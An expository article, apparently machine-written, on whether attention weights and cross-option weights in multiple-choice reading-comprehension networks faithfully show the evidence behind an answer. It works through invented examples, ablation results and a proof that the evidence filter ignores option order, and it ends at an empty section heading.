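# Cross-option weights in reading-comprehension models as explanations of the evidence used

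## Multiple-choice reading, learned weights and what makes an explanation faithful

In multiple-choice reading comprehension, a computer program receives a passage, a question about it and a short list of possible answers, called options, and must pick the correct one. Researchers borrowed the format from language exams, partly because answers are easy to mark. Some neural networks built for the task contain learned numbers, called weights, that compare the options with one another or relate the passage to each option. The designers of these networks have sometimes interpreted the weights as a record of the evidence behind an answer. Whether that interpretation is correct depends on what the weights do inside the network, and therefore on how the network gets from text to answer.

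A short example comes from RACE, a large collection of questions from English exams for Chinese pupils, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, use it to illustrate the task. In paraphrase, the passage has three sentences:

1. Anyone with a cold or flu should handle used tissues with care.
2. They should not leave dirty tissues on a desk or on the floor.
3. Somebody else will have to pick them up, and viruses could spread that way.

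The question is why it matters to deal with used tissues properly. The options are (A) it keeps the classroom tidy, (B) people hate picking up dirty tissues, (C) it stops colds and flu from spreading, and (D) picking up lots of tissues is hard work. The answer is C, although no sentence in the passage states it. A reader has to connect the viruses in sentence 3 with the colds in sentence 1. Options B and D share more words with the passage than C does. This is normal for RACE, where the right option is not a phrase copied from the text in 87% of questions, according to *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019).

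### From four readings to four probabilities

From about 2018 to 2022 most systems for this task followed one recipe. It goes back to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the pre-trained network of that name, where the task was to choose among four continuations of a sentence. *Beyond English-Only Reading Comprehension* (2019) spells out the version for passages:

1. Build one text per option, consisting of the passage, then the question, then that option. Four options make four texts.
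2. Run the network on each text separately. Each run ends in a vector $h_i$, a list of numbers that stands for the whole text. (In BERT it is the vector at a special marker placed before the first word.)
3. Multiply $h_i$ by a learned vector $w$ to get a single score, $s_i = w \cdot h_i$, which can be any number, positive or negative.
4. Convert the four scores into probabilities with a softmax.

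The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

With invented scores for the tissue question, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Option | Score $s_i$ | $e^{s_i}$ | Probability $q_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tidy classroom) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| B (people hate it) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 |
| C (stops colds and flu) | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.79 |
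| D (hard work) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The system answers C. Suppose the examiner then rewrites option B as a better decoy, and B's score rises to 2.5. The probability of C drops from 0.79 to 0.56. With this method, the options affect one another only through the denominator of the softmax, so C's score is still 3.0. The system computes that score from text that doesn't include option B.

Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, call this approach the score-based method and note that the widely used Hugging Face software library applies it to all its multiple-choice tasks. The options' scores also interact during training, which minimises $-\log q_k$, where $k$ is the right option. Since $q_k$ depends on all four scores, each training step raises the right option's score and lowers the others, with the largest reductions for wrong options that currently have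 high probability. Because the same learned parameters process every option, a system trained on four-option questions can answer questions with two or three, as Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) observe in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*.

Ghosal and colleagues removed this point of contact by training networks to label each option right or wrong on its own, with no softmax across options. This did better on most of their datasets but worse where the options were nearly identical. On Physical IQA, a test in which the two candidate solutions to a household problem often differ by a word or two, one network's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.7%. They suspect that the shared softmax helps a network pick up such small differences. That doesn't explain every result, since the softmax version also did better on Social IQA, where the options are quite dissimilar.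 Still, the results give some reason to think that comparing options is sometimes useful, and a designer might reasonably want to compare them earlier, using the vectors $h_i$, before any scores are computed. Cross-option weights are numbers that mix or compare what the network has computed for different options. An example is the "evidence filter" of Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Context Modeling with Evidence Filter for Multiple Choice Question Answering*.

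### Attention weights and fixed parameters

The word "weight" covers two quite different things in this literature, and much of the trouble with weights as explanations starts there.

One of them is the attention weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer (the design behind BERT and today's language models), defines attention as a weighted sum. For each position in a text, the network computes a value vector $v_j$ and a score for how well that position fits the one it is updating. A softmax turns the scores into weights $a_j$, which are never negative and add up to one. The output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$.

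Pretend that each sentence of the tissue passage is a single position. When the network processes the passage together with option C, the three scores might be 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0. The softmax gives weights of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.73, and the output is

$$0.12\,v_1 + 0.15\,v_2 + 0.73\,v_3,$$

so most of it comes from the sentence about viruses. With option A in the text the scores might be 0.0, 1.8 and 0.5. The weights are then 0.11, 0.70 and 0.19, and the sentence about desks and floors dominates. The passage is the same in both cases, but the network has computed the weights afresh.

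Real transformers do this many times over, for words and pieces of words. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates the vectors from the layer below. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head has its own learned matrices and therefore its own attention weights.

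Having many heads makes attention harder to use as an explanation. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 384 sets of attention weights for every position in every text, and somebody has to decide which of them to show or how to average them. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) starts from another problem. By the time a network computes most of its attention weights, the vector at the word "viruses" already contains information from the words around it, so a high weight there applies to the word in its context rather than to the word alone.

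The other kind of weight is a parameter that is learned in training and then stays the same for every question. Examples are the vector $w$ that scores the options, the matrices an attention head uses to compute its scores and values, and the two numbers the evidence filter learns in each layer.

A parameter that is the same for every question can have a large effect on every answer, but it cannot by itself show that sentence 3 mattered for the tissue question and sentence 1 for the next. Similarly, the price per square metre in a house-price formula affects the price of every house, but explaining why a particular house is expensive also requires its floor area. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single input, from global ones, which concern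 a model's behaviour in general. A fixed parameter could be part of a global explanation. An attention weight has the right form for a local explanation because it can differ from question to question, though the explanation it gives may not be correct.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual terms for discussing faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other.

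Suppose a network answering the tissue question has learned from thousands of exam questions that options about preventing illness tend to be right. It would choose C even with the passage blanked out. A display that highlights sentence 3 would be plausible, because a teacher would accept it, but unfaithful, because it misdescribes how this network chose its answer. Lyu and colleagues describe a way to produce such explanations, which is to ask people what they would base the answer on and then present their replies as the model's reasons.

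For the reverse case, they consider a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. An explanation lists "the" and "a" as the decisive words and omits "awesome" and "great". This looks absurd, but quirks in the training data can lead a program to rely on such words, and then the explanation is faithful. Somebody who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether the program really relies on those words or the explanation is wrong.

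The two properties can also move in opposite directions in practice. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) examined language models that judged how two sentences relate and cited words as evidence for their judgement, in the language of the input or in English.

When Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, gave its explanations in English, the words it cited often agreed better with those that human annotators had marked. For Bengali input, agreement rose from 0.375 to 0.507. But the model's judgements tended to depend less on the cited words. For Hindi, a measure of how much deleting those words harms the prediction fell from 0.719 to 0.461. For Chinese, however, both measures fell.

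Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this difference that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. They also argue that the measurement should not rely on the correct answers. If a network picks option B for the tissue question, a faithful explanation has to report what led to that choice, perhaps the words "picking up", even though no teacher would accept it as a reason.

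The definition is loose and depends mostly on what "reasoning process" means. Lyu and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed formal version, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. For claims about evidence, a narrower definition is enough: an explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly reports what the model's answer depended on. This definition treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it simplifies what it explains, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

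Even in the narrower sense, an explanation that gives one number per sentence assumes that the sentences contribute separately. In the tissue passage, "them" in sentence 3 refers to the dirty tissues of sentence 2, so the two sentences may well contribute only as a pair, in which case no division of credit between them would be quite right.

Explanations also differ in when they arise. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that tries to account for the model's answer after it is given. Alternatively, the model's own design is supposed to supply the explanation along with the answer. Attention weights are hard to classify. The network computes them on the way to its answer, so some researchers have regarded attention as "inherently interpretable", but Lyu and colleagues class the analysis of such internal structures as post-hoc. Under either classification, attention has to pass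 the same tests as any other explanation, because inherent interpretability is, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "a claim until proven otherwise".

### Three claims about the same weights

When the designers of a network say that its weights are interpretable, they may mean any of three things.

Researchers who call a model's weights an explanation may mean that the weights came out as intended. Yu and colleagues wanted their filter to subtract what the options have in common, so they expected its two weights to have opposite signs. After training, they did, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the weights matched their intuition and that the filter therefore explained itself. Anyone can check such a claim by printing the weights.

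They may mean that the weights show what influenced a particular answer. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires changing the text or the weights and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Reporting the weights alone is not enough. Nor is finding the right information inside the network, because a network can hold information it does not use. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded words' tense and grammatical number although neither was relevant to the task.

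Calling the weights an explanation may also mean that they pick out what a person would cite. *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* notes that exam candidates naturally justify an answer by pointing to sentences. Researchers can measure this kind of agreement, called plausibility, by asking annotators to mark those sentences and counting how many match the ones the weights pick out.

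None of these claims implies another. The imaginary network that prefers options about preventing illness could have a filter with exactly the intended signs and attention weights that peak on the sentence about viruses, and still answer C without using the passage. When people speak of the evidence a model used, they seem to be making the claim about influence, which the following sections test.

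## First step: find out what the weights multiply

A weight can only describe the thing it multiplies. In the earlier attention example, the weight of 0.73 multiplied the vector for the sentence about viruses, so it could indicate how much that sentence mattered. If it had multiplied the vector for a word in option D, it could not show which part of the passage mattered. Papers on multiple-choice reading use "attention" and "matrix" for both cases, and many networks contain both, so finding out what a weight multiplies requires reading the equations.

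Three networks from 2018 and 2019 show how much the answer can vary: Hierarchical Attention Flow, the Option Comparison Network and DCMN+. Their designs are outdated, but they are small enough to examine part by part, and their designers tested all three on RACE.

### Sentence weights averaged over the options

Zhu, Wei and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Attention Flow model in *Hierarchical Attention Flow for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (2018). The model predates BERT and uses recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, to encode the passage, question and options separately. After a first round of attention, guided by the question, it has one vector for each passage sentence and one for each option.

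Earlier networks for RACE had used only the question to find the relevant parts of the passage. Zhu and colleagues thought that many exam questions were too vague for that, so they used the options as well. Their network computes a relevance score for every pair of an option and a sentence, and a softmax turns each option's scores into weights. For the tissue passage, with invented numbers, the result might be:

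| | Sentence 1 (handle with care) | Sentence 2 (desk and floor) | Sentence 3 (viruses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tidy classroom) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B (people hate it) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C (stops colds and flu) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| D (hard work) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The network then uses only the bottom row. It forms a single summary of the passage, $r = 0.15\,v_1 + 0.35\,v_2 + 0.50\,v_3$, and scores all four options against it.

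Zhu and colleagues used heatmaps to illustrate how their network gathers evidence. The heatmaps show the rows before averaging, one row per option. But C's score depends on the average, where the rows for A, B and D count as much as C's own. The row for C alone therefore doesn't show the evidence for C, and the 0.80 isn't the weight that sentence 3 has in C's score.

The averaged weights are a better candidate, since they give one number per passage sentence and change with each question. Even so, they leave something out. If $a_j$ is the averaged weight of sentence $j$ and $o_i$ is the final vector for option $i$, the score is

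$$s_i = \sum_j a_j\,(v_j^{\top} W o_i),$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. The weight $a_j$ is the same for every option, and the term in brackets determines whether the sentence raises or lowers a particular option's score. A sentence with a high weight could therefore be an argument for the wrong answer.

The same network also has weights for comparing options. It scores each option vector against the other three and uses a softmax to form a weighted average of those three. It then subtracts this average from the option's vector and attaches the difference to that vector. These weights multiply only option vectors. Because the network encodes the options without the passage, replacing the tissue passage with a different one would not change the weights.

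Zhu and colleagues describe a question on which the comparison seems to have helped. The network scored the wrong option A slightly higher than the right option C without the comparison, but selected C with a score of 0.987 when the comparison was included. Anything the comparison weights contributed must have come from the wording of the question and the options.

### Comparing options word by word

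Encoding a whole option as one vector before comparing it with the others may lose small differences in wording. Ran, Li and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension* and built a network that compares options word by word. They modelled it on exam candidates who compare the options first and then go back to the text with the differences in mind.

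The network starts with BERT, used in the standard way except that it keeps a vector for every word instead of one for the whole text. The rest of the network has four stages.

1. **Attention between options.** Take a word from one option's text, with vector $t$, and the words of another option's text, with vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ (Each of these texts consists of the question and the option.) The network scores each pair as $v \cdot [u_i;\, t;\, u_i \circ t]$, where $v$ is a learned vector, the semicolons join lists end to end, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A softmax over the $u_i$ gives weights $a_i$, and the weighted average is $\bar{t} = \sum_i a_i u_i$.
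2. **Difference and product.** The network computes $t - \bar{t}$ and $t \circ \bar{t}$. Entries of the difference are near zero where the word resembles its counterpart in the other option. A learned layer combines these features for all the other options into one comparison vector $c$.
3. **Gate.** The network computes a gate $g$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and mixes the original word vector with the comparison: $g \circ t + (1-g) \circ c$.
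4. **Rereading.** Using the mixed vectors, the network computes attention between the words of the question and option and the words of the passage. After one more round of attention among the question and option words, it keeps the largest value in each entry and turns the result into a score.

This example uses options B and D of the tissue question because both are about how unpleasant it is to pick up tissues. It looks at the word "hate" in B. For simplicity, D is shortened to three words and each vector to two entries. All the numbers are invented.

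| Word in option D | Score | Weight | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| picking | 0.5 | 0.16 | (1, 0) |
| tissues | 0.1 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| hard | 2.0 | 0.73 | (2, −1) |

The weighted average is (1.62, −0.62). If the vector for "hate" is (2, 1), the difference is (0.38, 1.62) and the product is (3.24, −0.62). So "hate" and its counterpart in D differ little in the first entry and much more in the second, which the network can use to distinguish the two options.

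The gate determines how much the contrast matters. Suppose the first entry of the comparison vector is 0.5. With a gate of 0.9, the first entry of "hate" moves from 2 to 1.85. With a gate of 0.2, it moves from 2 to 0.80. The attention weights are identical, so someone who looked only at the 0.73 would miss the difference.

The 0.73 also belongs to the word "hard" in option D, not to any part of the passage. BERT has already processed each option together with the passage, so the passage may well have influenced the number, but we can't tell from the number which sentence did. Ran and colleagues cut questions to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and options to 16, so a comparison between two options has up to 46 × 46 = 2,116 weights. Four options make twelve such comparisons, with up to 25,392 weights in total, none of them for a word in the passage.

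Only the rereading stage has weights on the passage. With passages of up to 400 tokens, each option can have up to 18,400 weights in the relevant direction, from question and option words to passage words. To get a figure for sentence 3, a researcher would have to add up the weights of its words and then decide how to combine the results for up to 46 question and option words. A plain average wouldn't match the network, which keeps only the largest value in each entry, so some words may have little effect on the score.

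Ran and colleagues don't show either set of weights. They claim that comparing options improves accuracy, and that their network "has learned certain reasoning skills". To explain which evidence the network used, the rereading weights would be the place to start, even though the network is named for "option comparison".

### A selector that discards sentences

*DCMN+* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a "dual co-matching network" with two additions, which its designers also modelled on the habits of exam candidates. One addition selects whole sentences from the passage and the other compares options, so they need separate treatment.

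The selector scores each sentence against the question and an option. In its simpler version, it takes each word of the option, finds the most similar word in the sentence, and averages these similarities. It does the same for the question and adds the two averages. The only learned weights in this version are those of the encoder, the pre-trained network that supplies the word vectors. Another version adds learned matrices. In both versions, the network keeps only the $K$ highest-scoring sentences.

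The score therefore only ranks the sentences and doesn't multiply anything. If a sentence that scored 1.8 and one that scored 1.1 are both selected, the difference in their scores has no further effect. Reporting the scores as degrees of importance would describe how the selector ranked the sentences rather than how much each one contributed to the answer.

The cut itself is more informative. A sentence with an attention weight of 0.05 can still contribute a little, whereas a discarded sentence never reaches the stages that score the options. If the encoder processes the shortened passage afresh, the discarded sentence did not contribute. But this doesn't show that the selected sentences produced the answer, because later stages might not use them.

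Zhang and colleagues' figures are a reason for some caution here. They inspected 50 RACE questions and judged that 87% needed at most two sentences of the passage. But with the learned selector and the smaller version of BERT, accuracy was 60.5% when the network kept two sentences, 66.8% when it kept four and 66.2% when it kept six. The selector may often rank a necessary sentence third or fourth, or the network may benefit from sentences that a person wouldn't need, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

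The option comparison in DCMN+ resembles Ran and colleagues'. For options $i$ and $j$, the network computes

$$G = \mathrm{softmax}(H_i W H_j^{\top}),$$

where $H_i$ and $H_j$ hold the word vectors of the two options and $W$ is a learned matrix. $G$ has a row for each word of one option and a column for each word of the other. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a sentence-level comparison and contrast it with attention between words, but their equation is a softmax over pairs of words, which is hard to tell apart from attention. According to their equations, the encoder also processes the options separately from the passage, so $G$ contains nothing about the passage at all. Passage words get weights of their own only later, when the network matches the selected sentences with the question and with each option.

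### The weights side by side

Something called a "matrix" may not contain any weights. Zhang and Yamana (2022), in *HRCA+*, organise their network around a 3×3 "PQO matrix" that contains no learned numbers. Its rows and columns stand for passage, question and option, and each cell names an attention computation, such as using the option to update the passage. The designers chose the order in which the network runs these computations.

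The table below puts it next to the other objects, with the evidence filter of Yu and colleagues for comparison.

| Object | Rows and columns | Fixed or per question | A number for each passage sentence? | Offered as evidence of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Attention Flow, evidence gathering | Options × passage sentences, then averaged over options | Per question | Yes | Heatmaps for example questions |
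| Hierarchical Attention Flow, option comparison | Options × options | Per question | No | None (accuracy and one example) |
| Option Comparison Network, comparison | Words of question and option × the same for another option | Per question | No | None (accuracy) |
| Option Comparison Network, rereading | Passage words × words of question and option | Per question | Only after adding up words | None |
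| DCMN+, sentence selector | One score per sentence | Per question | Yes, but only for ranking | None (accuracy for different $K$) |
| DCMN+, option comparison | Words of one option × words of another | Per question | No | None (accuracy, also by type of question) |
| Evidence filter | Options × options | Fixed after training | No | Opposite signs of its two values |
| HRCA+, PQO matrix | Passage, question and option × the same three | Fixed by design, not learned | No | None |

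### Why a gain in accuracy doesn't show what the weights mean

Accuracy appears often in the last column because researchers usually justify a new component with an ablation, in which they remove the component and measure how much worse the network does. Ran and colleagues report that their network answered 66.8% of RACE's test questions correctly with option comparison and 66.1% without it. They take the drop as a sign that considering the correlations between options is effective.

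A difference of 0.7 points is about 35 of the 4,934 test questions. Nearly all of it comes from the high-school exams, where accuracy fell from 64.8% to 63.9%. On the middle-school exams, accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.5%. Differences of this size can be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. For example, Zhang and colleagues report 66.0% in one table and 67.1% in another for their basic matching network, with the same version of BERT and the same development questions. That 1.1-point gap is larger than the gain from either of their two additions with that version of BERT.

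Even if the 0.7-point gain is real and would appear in every repetition, it doesn't show why the component helps. The component might work as its designers intended, by lining up contrasting words such as "hate" and "hard". It might also help because it adds parameters, since for four options the layer that combines the comparisons has about four million weights with the smaller BERT. Or the attention weights might be close to uniform, with all the benefit coming from subtracting a rough average of the other options. All three would produce a gain, but only the first would make the weights worth reading.

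To separate them, an experimenter would have to keep the component and change its weights, for instance by making them all equal. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did something similar to six pre-trained networks, but not on multiple-choice reading. They replaced every attention matrix with its average over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the input, and trained a small classifier on top of the frozen network. Performance fell by only 8% on average compared with the same set-up using normal attention.

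The effect varied a lot between tasks. In RoBERTa-base, the score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Stronger networks also tended to lose more. So input-specific attention is useful for at least some tasks. But a network with attention can do well on a task without relying much on the weights it computes for each input, and we can't tell from its accuracy when that is happening.

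*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) is an even closer parallel. Raman, Chan and colleagues studied question-answering networks with an added module that draws on a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts such as "a child can be found in a classroom". The module computes attention weights over chains of facts, and earlier researchers had presented those weights as explanations. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the module raised one network's accuracy from 62.0% to 66.8%, which looks like good evidence that the network was using the facts.

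Raman and colleagues then froze the trained network and deleted all but ten of the graph's connections. Accuracy was still 66.8%. When they instead set the module's entire output to zero, accuracy was 64.8%, so more than half of the gain remained without any information from the module. Perhaps training with the module had improved the rest of the network, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

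The result was different on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. The module raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.9%, but deleting the connections lowered it to 52.2%. The gain that survived the deletion was the larger of the two, and no one could have told from the gains alone which one depended on the facts.

The evidence for comparing options is also inconsistent. Unlike Ran and colleagues, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to judge each option on its own in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Single-choice Decision and Transfer Learning*. In *Transfer Learning Enhanced Single-choice Decision for Multi-choice Question Answering*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that this approach scored 87.9% on RACE, against 87.1% for the same pre-trained network with a shared softmax.

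Jiang and colleagues argue that people taking exams consider options one by one, while Ran and colleagues argue that people compare them. One design improved accuracy by 0.7 points and the other by 0.8. Both gains may be genuine, since the networks differ in other ways, but they aren't evidence for either account of how people take exams, because the same reasoning would then confirm two opposite accounts.

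A component that helps one network also may not help another. In Hierarchical Attention Flow, using the options rather than the question to gather evidence raised the score on the development questions by a full point, more than any other part that Zhu and colleagues removed. But when Zhang and colleagues put a rough version of that network's matching scheme on top of BERT, the combined model scored 64.2%, slightly below the 64.6% of BERT alone.

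### What replaced these networks

Better pre-trained networks soon mattered more than better comparison components. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replacing the larger BERT with XLNet, a newer pre-trained network, raised accuracy on RACE from 72.0% to 80.1% without any added components. All the parts of DCMN+ together added 3.8 points to BERT and 2.7 to XLNet. Hierarchical Attention Flow had reached 46.0% in 2018. By November 2020, Jiang and colleagues had reached 90.7% with a single network that was trained on extra data and did not compare options.

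Meanwhile, T5 and UnifiedQA treated many language tasks as producing text from text, so one network could handle all of them. They scored 87.1% and 89.4% on RACE, according to results that Cui and colleagues collected. Some researchers kept building specialised designs. The network in *Differentiating Choices via Commonality for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), for instance, computes a separate representation of the question for each option.

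Most questions of this kind now go to general-purpose language models. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) uses the high-school part of RACE to study how to score such models, including several from the Qwen3 family. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) found the reading questions in its own collection generally easy for current models.

A general-purpose model usually receives the passage, the question and all the options in a single prompt. It has no separate component for comparing the options, so any comparison has to happen in its ordinary layers, including their attention heads. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that give one option's label clearly more weight than the others.

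## The evidence filter and the claim that it explains itself

Yu and colleagues released their network in 2020 and presented it at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in 2022. They wanted it to find the useful sentences in a passage without anyone marking them first. Earlier researchers had either trained networks on annotated evidence or devised rules for guessing which sentences mattered, and both approaches take a lot of human work. Yu and colleagues hoped to get the same benefit by comparing the answer options.

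### OpenBookQA and the baby's eye colour

They tested the network on OpenBookQA, a dataset that Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues introduced in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018) and modelled on open-book exams. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, such as that metal conducts heat. To write a question, a paid online worker combined one of these facts with another piece of common knowledge and wrote four options. The worker had to revise the question until two simple programs, one using text search and the other word association, both got it wrong. Then at least four out of five other workers had to answer it correctly. The dataset has 4,957 questions for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing. People get about 92% right, and Wizwand's *Question Answering on OpenBook-QA (Accuracy and Performance Gain)* lists a 2026 result of 91.6% for Mistral Small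 24B, a language model.

The questions come without a passage, so a search program has to put one together. Yu and colleagues took the 30 best-matching sentences from a collection of about 7,300 facts. The resulting passage is a list of separate statements, most of which are useless.

Their example is a question about the best way to guess a baby's eye colour. The options are (A) the surroundings the baby is born in, (B) the parents' usual diet, (C) a random guess and (D) the family's genealogy records. The answer is D. The retrieved sentences include "Eye color is an inherited characteristic" and "Parents are genetic contributors", but also statements about seals, frogs, the earth's crust and the diet of plants.

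Yu and colleagues made two assumptions about such lists:

- A sentence that is about equally relevant to all the options is probably not useful. Their example is a sentence explaining that an object's colour depends on how it reflects or emits light, which has nothing to do with any of the four options.
- A sentence that serves as evidence is probably closely related to the right option and unrelated to the wrong ones.

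Both are reasonable rules of thumb, but their own example has awkward cases. The sentence about plants' diet is more closely related to option B than to the others, but it isn't evidence for any option. The sentence about inheritance is essential, yet it shares no words with any option. A network can identify it as favouring D only if it has already learned that genealogy has to do with inheritance.

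### From 24 layers to one score per option

The network is BERT-large with some additions. It works as follows:

1. **Extraction.** BERT processes the passage, the question and one option together, as in the standard recipe. After each of its 24 layers, the network pools the result, which means that it reduces the vectors for all the words to a single vector $h_i$ for option $i$.
2. **Filter.** At each layer, the network multiplies the four options' vectors by a 4×4 matrix $A$, with $\alpha$ on the diagonal and $\beta$ everywhere else. Option 1 becomes $\alpha h_1 + \beta(h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$.
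3. **Residual connection and layer normalisation.** The network adds the original vector back and standardises the result:
$$h_i' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_i + \alpha h_i + \beta\sum_{j \neq i} h_j\Big)$$
4. **Block fusion.** Each option now has 24 vectors, one per layer (or "block"). The network combines them in a weighted sum, with one learned weight per layer and a learned constant.
5. **Score.** A final learned layer scores each option's combined vector, and the usual softmax follows.

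The first stage, which Yu and colleagues call "evidence extraction", is ordinary BERT. Its output vector mixes information from the passage, the question and the option. According to the equations, the filtered vectors go to the fusion layer and never back to BERT, so BERT still processes each option's text without reference to the others. The filters add 48 learned parameters and the fusion layer adds 25, compared with hundreds of millions in BERT-large.

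The following example shows what the filter does, using invented two-entry vectors with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -0.3$.

| Option | Vector from BERT | After the filter | With the original added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (surroundings) | (2, 0) | (0.2, −1.2) | (2.2, −1.2) |
| B (diet) | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (2.2, 1.1) |
| C (random guess) | (2, 0) | (0.2, −1.2) | (2.2, −1.2) |
| D (genealogy) | (2, 3) | (0.2, 2.7) | (2.2, 5.7) |

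All four options have the same first entry, and the filter shrinks it from 2 to 0.2. In the second entry, D still stands out. Yu and colleagues hope that the shared part contains the useless sentences and the distinctive part contains the evidence. But the question also appears in all four texts, so the shared 2 could come from the question. And the 3 for option D could come from the word "genealogy" in the option itself, whatever the passage contains.

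The last column shows the effect of the residual connection, which adds a component's input to its output, so that the result is $F(x) + x$ instead of $F(x)$. The component then only has to learn what to change. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced these connections for very deep networks. In the paper's tests, an image classifier with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18 when neither had the connections (28.5% against 27.9%), but clearly fewer when both did (25.0% against 27.9%). In the evidence filter, the connection adds each option's full original vector back to the output. This brings the shared entry in the example back up to 2.2, so we can't tell from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alone how much of the shared part survives.

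Layer normalisation comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. It takes one vector $x$ at a time, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Each entry then gets its own learned gain $g$ and bias $b$:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{g}{\sigma} \circ (x - \mu) + b$$

Without the gain and bias, layer normalization turns (1, 2, 3, 6) into (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). It gives the same result for (10, 20, 30, 60), because rescaling a whole vector makes no difference. The filter can therefore affect the answer only by changing the proportions between the entries of an option's vector.

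### Why the matrix has only two numbers

In early experiments, Yu and colleagues let all 16 entries of the matrix vary freely and started each from its own random value. They noticed that the network could then give a different answer when they shuffled the options.

Suppose, for example, that training leaves −0.9 in row 1, column 4 of the matrix, and −0.2 in row 4, column 1. With the eye-colour options in their usual order, the network subtracts 0.9 times D's vector from A's, but only 0.2 times A's vector from D's. If someone swaps the two options, so that genealogy comes first and surroundings last, the network subtracts 0.9 times the surroundings vector from the genealogy vector, and only 0.2 times the genealogy vector from the surroundings vector. The options' scores may change too, although the question is the same.

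Yu and colleagues tested one trained network of this kind on three random orderings of the options and got accuracies of 63.8%, 63.6% and 63.0%, or 319, 318 and 315 correct answers out of 500. The number of answers that changed was probably larger than the differences between these totals, because a newly correct answer cancels a newly wrong one.

Their remedy was to use one value, $\alpha$, for the whole diagonal and one value, $\beta$, for all the other entries. The proof that this works is short. Let $H$ be the table whose four rows are the options' vectors. Reordering the options amounts to multiplying $H$ by a matrix $R$ of zeros and ones that has exactly one 1 in every row and every column. The order makes no difference if filtering the reordered options gives the same result as reordering the filtered ones:

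$$A(RH) = R(AH)$$

This holds if $AR = RA$, which we can check entry by entry. For row $i$ and column $j$,

$$(AR)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}R_{kj} = \alpha R_{ij} + \beta\sum_{k \neq i} R_{kj}.$$

Column $j$ of $R$ adds up to 1, so the last sum is $1 - R_{ij}$, and

$$(AR)_{ij} = (\alpha - \beta)R_{ij} + \beta.$$

Working out $(RA)_{ij}$ gives the same expression, this time because the rows of $R$ add up to 1. So the two products are equal for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The later stages process every option with the same parameters, so shuffling the options only shuffles the scores.

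Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved the converse in *Deep Sets*, that a matrix of this kind respects reordering only if its diagonal entries are all equal and its other entries are all equal. This is because a reordering can move any option to any position, and any pair of options to any pair of positions, so the matrix must treat all options alike and all pairs alike. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) derives the same two-number form by splitting the input into its average and the deviations from it, then rescaling each by its own number.

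The form of the filter thus follows entirely from the requirement that the order of the options shouldn't matter. A network that used such a matrix to compare four photographs or four chess moves would need the same two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Any connection between the filter and evidence must come from the vectors it multiplies and the trained values of these parameters.

### How much the filter helped

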